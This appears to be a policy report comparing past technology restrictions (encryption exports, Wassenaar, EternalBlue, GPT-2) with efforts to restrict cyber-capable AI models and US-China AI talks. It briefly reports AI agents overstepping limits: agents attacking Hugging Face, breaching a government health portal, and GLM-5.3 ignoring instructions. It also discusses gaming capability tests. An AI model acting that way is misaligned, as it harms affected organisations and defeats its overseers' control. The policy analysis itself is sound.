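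By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. On average, the products were about as good as American ones. Criminals and foreign governments could therefore get strong encryption, while ordinary users mostly relied on the encryption that came with their software. Commey's model predicts this pattern when sophisticated users find substitutes faster than everyone else. The controls may still have helped the NSA for years, because many of its targets presumably used the weak versions too.

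The rules also produced some odd decisions. When the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a book on cryptography and a disk containing the same source code, the State Department allowed the book but not the disk. Karn and two others each sued, arguing that the First Amendment protects code as speech. The courts were divided, and two of the three cases continued after most of the controls had been lifted.

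Pressure from industry and Congress probably mattered more. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, and the government stopped requiring licenses for 56-bit products in 1998. A majority of the House, 258 members, eventually sponsored a bill to relax the controls further. In January 2000, the Commerce Department lifted nearly all the remaining limits on commercial products, though not for sanctioned countries or foreign governments.

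Software continued to support weak, export-grade encryption after the policy behind it ended. In March 2015, researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack in which someone intercepting a connection makes the browser accept an export-grade key and then cracks it within hours. Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* described a similar attack, Logjam. After a week of preparation, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute, and 7% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. Threatpost traced a third attack, DROWN, to the same export-era encryption. Americans were as exposed as anyone else, although the government had intended the weak encryption for foreigners.

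### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that voluntarily coordinate their export controls. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the group to add tools for "intrusion software" to its controls, after activists found that repressive governments were using Western surveillance products against dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes the resulting controls. Britain and France were restricting sales by their own companies, so commercial advantage is an unlikely motive.

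The difficulty was the definition of intrusion software. It covered software that evades monitoring or defeats protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program follow outside instructions. The arrangement controlled products for operating such software and technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The security companies Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition covered legitimate products that hook into other programs to protect them. The definition also covered researchers' test exploits.

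In 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed an even broader rule that could have required a licence for anyone sending an exploit abroad or sharing it with a foreign national. The proposal made no exception for security research, so a researcher who found a flaw in a German company's product might have had to apply for a licence before showing the company proof. The department withdrew the proposal after many objections.

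American negotiators tried to narrow the Wassenaar Arrangement's text in December 2016 and failed. A year later, the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and the Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* records new definitions of both terms. They also narrowed one control to software specially designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advised the American delegation, told CyberScoop that researchers doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad. Hinck thought the definition might still catch other legitimate products.

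It is unclear how much the control helped dissidents. After the EU adopted it in 2015, reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern governments kept appearing, though some may have concerned earlier sales. Meanwhile, defenders waited four years for their exemptions. China's draft licence for vulnerability-finding tools could cause the same problem for defenders. Rivals in AI are only months apart, so a correction that took four years would come far too late.

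### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story from May 2017. Former employees said officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. But the exploit produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence, and one former employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite".

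In August 2016, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency then warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the group published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools, and on 12 May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files so they could demand a ransom. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers, including some at British hospitals and Russia's interior ministry. In June, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. State hackers in North Korea, Russia and China have used the exploit, causing billions of dollars in damage, according to an account in Task & Purpose.

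Users had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry. Landolt and colleagues assume that installation takes about nine weeks (63 days), so it is unsurprising that many computers were still vulnerable. The Shadow Brokers had also published a working exploit that even a novice could use, whereas turning a description of the flaw into an attack would have taken skill.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military and criticized governments for stockpiling flaws (Fortune, 2017). Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, replied that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". The agency disclosed 91% of them, according to its director, whom Schneier quotes in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*. That percentage is not very reassuring, because an agency has the most reason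 to keep the flaws that give it access to the most computers, and those do the most harm if they leak.

Secrecy did give some defenders time. During those years, the US military and many other institutions updated especially vulnerable software, so the flaw could have done more damage if it had leaked in 2014. But most defenders could not prepare for a flaw they had never heard of. By contrast, Anthropic gives selected defenders its model and reports the flaws it finds to maintainers.

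### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model predicted the next word in a text and could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI paused between releases to allow time to study the risks and benefits.

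OpenAI admitted at the outset that other researchers could reproduce the model. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Soon afterwards, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling published a full-sized copy, as Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2*. They estimated that the computing, which Google provided, cost about $50,000. They argued that publishing the model was justified because many others could do the same and because the best tools for detecting machine-written text were themselves language models.

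The delay lasted as long as it did partly because others cooperated. Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his own copy of the model in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers, according to CSET. OpenAI also gave four research organisations early access so that they could study misuse, bias and detection. This resembled a defender-first window, but it produced no fix comparable to a software patch. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

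Many AI researchers suspected that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 for publicity. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academics in the field thought the model was nothing special and saw no other reason to withhold it. EFF did not decide whether withholding the model was right, but it criticised the release strategy and warned against hinting at dangers without evidence. People working on AI policy were more favourable because they wanted researchers to start discussing when to withhold dangerous work.

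In November 2019, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of GPT-2. A company that cared only about publicity would have had little reason to volunteer this. The finding also suggests that the danger was smaller than feared, because the Brown students' copy had already been available for more than two months. Withholding the full model also protected less once the August version was out, because readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible, at 6.91 on a ten-point scale compared with 6.72.

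The same accusation returned with Mythos Preview. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls the pattern "scare, hype, release" and points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all now at Anthropic, co-wrote the 2019 announcement. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 two months after Mythos Preview fits the pattern. But people who sincerely worried about misuse in 2019 might well worry about it in 2026, so the overlap in names is weak evidence of motive. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* notes a more important difference between the two cases, that there is now evidence of the danger. Software maintainers have patched real flaws that Mythos Preview found, while OpenAI could only describe what someone might do with GPT-2.

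### The cases side by side

| Case | Motive | How long it held | What changed it | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption: limits on exporting strong products | Spying on foreign targets; critics also suspected control of encryption at home | Into the late 1990s; mostly gone by January 2000 | Foreign products, industry lobbying and Congress | American software firms; users everywhere, as late as 2015 |
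| Wassenaar: licences for tools used with intrusion software | Protecting dissidents from surveillance | Four years before the main exemptions; the rest remained | Objections from defenders | Security firms and researchers |
| EternalBlue: secrecy about a Windows flaw | Spying | More than five years | Theft | Organisations that had not installed the patch |
| GPT-2: delayed release of the full model | Preventing fake news and spam; critics suspected publicity-seeking | Nine months, with a public copy after about six | OpenAI's staged plan, with copies already available | Researchers who wanted to study or check the model |

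In these cases, officials' motives were a poor guide to the effects of their decisions. The Wassenaar control had the most generous purpose, yet it threatened work that protects people from hackers. Encryption controls and EternalBlue both served American intelligence but left Americans and everyone else exposed. In all three cases, officials either failed to foresee how much defenders needed the restricted technology or gave that need too little weight.

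### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Encryption software was hard to control because so many people could make it. Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, one of the best-known programs, and it spread abroad even though people had uploaded it only to American sites. By contrast, only a handful of developers, nearly all of them American or Chinese, have models that come close to Mythos Preview, and all of them need large numbers of advanced chips. Governments can restrict the supply of chips much more easily than the supply of programmers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work against open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

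That scarcity is temporary for any given level of ability. In January, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that training GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that he could now train a slightly better model for $73, a fall in cost of about 2.5-fold a year (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $16 million after two years and about $1 million after five. The rate for a small text model may not hold for a frontier model, but the calculation suggests that a shortage of computing power can protect a lead for a few years at most.

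Hosting makes a larger difference. A company that sold encryption software could not see what customers did with it or take it back, whereas Anthropic can monitor the use of Claude and withdraw access. Hosting also makes the old rules a poor fit. Hoefer points out that export law deals with the transfer of an identifiable item, and asks whether the export of a hosted model is its weights, each answer it gives or the capability itself. The provider's control also makes access less reliable for customers. The encryption rules could not disable a program that someone already had, but the June order cut off existing users of Fable 5. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that the power to switch off access would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their products, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

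A weakened hosted model is also easier to replace than export-grade encryption. Anthropic can change Fable's filters for every customer at once, so no forgotten copies should be left to cause trouble in 15 years. But software that people couldn't check because they lacked access may last much longer than the weakened model. For example, a router with an undiscovered flaw can stay in use for years after its manufacturer gets a better model.

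Open weights remove most of these differences, because people can copy a file of weights as easily as a program. Running a model takes much more hardware than running an encryption program, but the user does not have to pay for the training. The substitutes are also already popular. By mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, and users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times. The situation resembles encryption in 1999 for tasks that these models do well enough, but not for building difficult exploits, where independent testers found in July that Kimi K3 was still well behind.

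*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the quick end of the June order showed how hard it is to sustain a restriction while others offer comparable models. The encryption case supports the general point, but the June order lasted only 18 days, which is too short to test it. The government lifted the order after Anthropic had agreed to new safeguards, so competition may not have been the reason.

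If the United States tries to require licenses for publishing model weights, developers may repeat Karn's argument. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Developers may have a weaker case than Karn did, because nobody can read billions of parameters the way programmers read source code.

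Encryption is also a misleading precedent because it mainly protects its users, so restricting it hurt defenders almost by definition. A cyber-capable model is about as useful for attack as for defence. The tools in the Wassenaar dispute could also be used for both, and the eventual remedy exempted particular defensive activities. Anthropic and OpenAI do something similar when they approve users for particular kinds of work.

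EternalBlue shows the danger of theft, but one patch closes the hole that a stolen exploit uses, whereas a stolen model could keep finding new holes if the thief had the hardware to run it. Anthropic's backlog of more than 4,000 flaw reports with no known patch is more like EternalBlue. A thief with that list would not need the model or its expensive hardware, and many maintainers of the affected software could not respond as Microsoft did in 2017.

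## Forecasts and talks: whether rivals could hold back together

The older restrictions weakened when outsiders built or stole a substitute. For Mythos Preview, the most likely substitute is a Chinese model, and several forecasters have tried to predict when one would be good enough. Once the United States and China both have such models, neither government acting alone can keep them from criminals. The two governments have been discussing AI risks since September, but the few measures they have announced would not restrict any model.

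### When a Chinese model would equal Mythos

In June, Elon Musk wrote on X that a Chinese model would probably match Claude Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk*. Shen took this to mean before the end of 2026. Tang named no test, and he was talking about Fable 5, not Mythos Preview. A developer could match the programming and reasoning that the public sees in Fable 5 without matching the hacking skill that its filters block.

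The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) expects a Chinese model to reach parity in February 2027. The introduction to ChinaTalk's podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment* cites that date without defining parity. The forecasting group Sentinel has made two forecasts with different thresholds.

| Forecaster | What the new model has to match | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, April 2026 | Mythos, with open weights | 15 December 2026 on average (90% range: May 2026 to May 2028) |
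| Jie Tang, June 2026 | Fable 5 | Before the first quarter of 2027 |
| IAPS | Mythos | February 2027 |
| Sentinel, later forecast | 160 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 73% chance of a Chinese model by March 2027 |

Only Sentinel's later forecast has a threshold that anyone can check, which is 160 points on an index of general ability. But a model could reach that score and still be mediocre at hacking.

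Fortune (2026) reported that Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July, although many observers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had thought this was at least six months away.

### What the autumn releases matched

The best candidate so far is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It came within 3 percentage points of Mythos 5 on one important cyber benchmark, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. It also got the highest score of any open-weight model on the cyber tests of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. But a model with a good benchmark score can still have weaknesses. GLM-5.3 did well on CyberGym, yet it completed few of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, as AsiaOne reported in October.

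A newer test suggests that the gap in attacks on whole networks is closing too. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, had several of them break into two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report. In the harder network, where the models had to get from one company's systems into another's, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

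In another November test, the Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in web applications and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected 93% of them in every run, more than any of five American models. Those five models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, so the result is no evidence about Mythos.

Chinese models have therefore probably matched or nearly matched Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting single flaws, and Tang's forecast looks about right for those tasks. It is less certain that they match it at long attacks. AISI or CAISI could settle this by running the tests used on Mythos Preview in April on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

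The American models have also improved since then. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, the day Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later. A Chinese model that equalled Mythos Preview in early November was seven months behind it, at the upper end of the lag AISI measured in July.

How much that remaining lead matters depends on why access is restricted. A hospital with unpatched software is in danger once criminals can download a model good enough to break in, even if the newest American model is much better. A government that wants to stay ahead cares about how far rivals are behind the newest model. Parity with Mythos Preview would therefore remove much of the safety case for restricting that model, but the case for restricting GPT-6 Cyber or Mythos 5.2 could survive.

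### Three scenarios for a Chinese Mythos

In July, ChinaTalk's essay *China's Mythos Moment*, which has the same title as the podcast, laid out three scenarios for how China might handle such a model, using a fictional Z.ai model called GLM 6.

In the open-release scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of the announcement. Security experts discover that the model can find zero-days as well as Mythos, while companies around the world adopt it because it is cheap. The Chinese government worries about attacks on Chinese companies but likes the economic gains, so it does not act against the model. It then introduces stricter licensing that covers hacking ability, so GLM 6 is the last model of its kind to be released without supervision.

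The vetted-access scenario is a Chinese version of Project Glasswing. Ministries and large state companies, such as the electricity network operator State Grid, get the model first and use it to repair their own systems. Meanwhile, the Ministry of State Security uses it to look for flaws it can exploit abroad. Officials keep evaluating the model because nobody wants the blame for releasing it. Eventually Z.ai sells access over the internet and publishes only a weakened version.

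In the third scenario, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and the public hears only rumours.

Two guests on the podcast expected something like vetted access. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out that Chinese developers already submit test results to the internet regulator before releasing a model. Those tests mostly cover political content, but he expected the regulator to add hacking. The regulator had recently made the developer MiniMax add safeguards against malicious code. If a Chinese developer suddenly reached Mythos's level, he predicted that the government would get access first, then selected companies, and that the developer would eventually release the weights openly. Kevin Xu, who writes about Chinese technology, also expected a delay so that banks and operators of public infrastructure could patch their systems first.

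The events of October and November best fit open release with some voluntary limits by developers. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks after announcing the model, although Artificial Analysis found that it never refused a question on safety grounds. That same week, Premier Li Qiang praised open source at a conference co-hosted by the internet regulator, but a DeepSeek researcher there said his laboratory was considering limits on some capabilities.

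Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba decided to withhold the weights of its flagship model, which resembles the end of the vetted-access scenario. But the main feature of that scenario is a period in which only chosen defenders can use the model, and Alibaba has not announced one. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep the weights private.

The secrecy scenario is hard to rule out, and part of it may already be true. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the published Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, while a similar version trained without the safety measures scored 90.5%. Moonshot has therefore built a more dangerous model than the one it released, and the public does not know whether any ministry has used it. A country can publish one model and keep a better one secret, so evidence that it releases models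 openly does not count against the secrecy scenario.

### The talks since September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng prepared the AI agreement in September at talks that Bessent called very successful (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)). According to the news site Arab 48, Bessent said before the summit that the two had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

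On 25 September, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments published nearly identical descriptions, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but the American one used Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one used "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. More seriously, the White House document did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents it would cover.

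Four days later, six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It involves no Chinese company, so it gives Beijing no assurance about how Washington will use American models. Its outside audits could still help the talks if the auditors found incidents that a company would otherwise have kept to itself.

Bessent was more specific on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails"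 for AI. This was a change for Trump, who had resisted regulation, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The most specific result concerned weapons. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI in Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions. This would hardly limit hacking, because a spy who approves each target before a model attacks it is involved in the decision. The Vapor Panda campaign, for example, was directed by a person.

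Competition continued during the summit. The American rule on chips and remote computing took effect on the day the leaders met, and the administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had suggested after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed, and the November results do little to contradict him. He explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

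### What joint restraint would need

Even an incident channel requires preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents to them. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share with each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

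These thresholds apply after something has gone wrong. To restrict models jointly, the two countries would need a capability threshold that applies before a model is released. Moonshot's policy is to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That would be a poor basis for an agreement, because each improvement in a restricted American model would allow Moonshot to publish a more dangerous open one.

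A fixed threshold would avoid this problem, although someone would have to choose it and reliably measure models against it. Suppose the two countries agreed to restrict any model that finished AISI's range, The Last Ones, in at least 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview did in April. A model that finishes the range 40% of the time would still fall below that threshold in about one of every six tests. A developer could repeat the test until it got a low score, so the agreement would have to fix the number of attempts and require developers to report every result.

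Both sides would also have to trust the tests. American testers can download Chinese open-weight models and examine them, but Chinese testers cannot examine Mythos. Anthropic could let them query the model on its own computers, but that would give access to people it has deliberately excluded. A third country might do the testing, but Britain's AISI, the obvious candidate, belongs to an American ally. A developer facing restrictions would also want a low score and could submit a weaker version of its model. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would not help with any of this unless each side could also repeat the other's tests.

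Open weights need their own rule because developers cannot withdraw them after release. Axios reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. An agreement could require a longer delay, with warnings to the owners of vulnerable software. Removing hacking material from the training data looks less promising. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33% on Moonshot's benchmark, so the company's filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement over that score. Colville concluded that filtering slows the growth of hacking skill but does not stop it while general programming ability keeps improving.

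A strict rule would also hurt some defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked the American company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried American models for its defence, then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) used this case to argue against banning Chinese models from the United States. An agreement that kept new open models off the market would cause a similar problem for defenders unless companies like Hugging Face could quickly get approved access to a restricted model.

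The hardest requirement to meet would be detecting secret use by governments. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and a large new data centre is also hard to hide. But an intelligence agency that already has a model's weights can run them in an ordinary data centre, where outsiders cannot tell what the computers are doing. Its attacks may be discovered, but investigators often cannot identify the model used.

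### The case for an agreement and the case against

Both governments have reason to fear attacks that neither ordered. Leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios. China's Commerce Ministry cited criminals and terrorists when it explained its draft controls. Both countries also have a problem with uncontrolled agents. Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. If one country's agent accidentally attacked the other country, a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

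Restricting what criminals can download would also do little to hinder intelligence services, which can use unreleased models. In Commey's theory, casual attackers like these criminals are the main reason to restrict a model, so an agreement that left intelligence services unrestricted could still achieve much of the available benefit.

The first argument against joint restraint is that both states want the capability. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, urged the country to "create and sustain cyber overmatch", meaning clear superiority. The company would profit from that policy, but the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos suggests that the government is interested too. China's reporting rules give the state early knowledge of flaws. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen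 Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that some countries could already find vulnerabilities quickly and in large numbers. A minister who believes this would be reluctant to give up the same ability in exchange for a promise he cannot check.

Distrust could weaken even an agreement about accidents. To explain how an agent broke into a Chinese system, American officials might have to reveal a flaw that Chinese spies could use elsewhere. Triolo thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how both sides protected such information. Restraint would also be harder for Chinese developers, who would have to give up some of the openness that has won them users abroad. American developers can restrict a hosted model and still sell a filtered version.

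A ban on secret use by governments is therefore unrealistic for now. A temporary limit on publishing the weights of the most capable models is more plausible, because neither side would have to inspect the other's intelligence services. Anyone can see when a company has published a model's weights, and anyone with enough hardware can test them. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to American chips or to restricted models for some Chinese defenders, but Washington has been moving in the opposite direction on chips.
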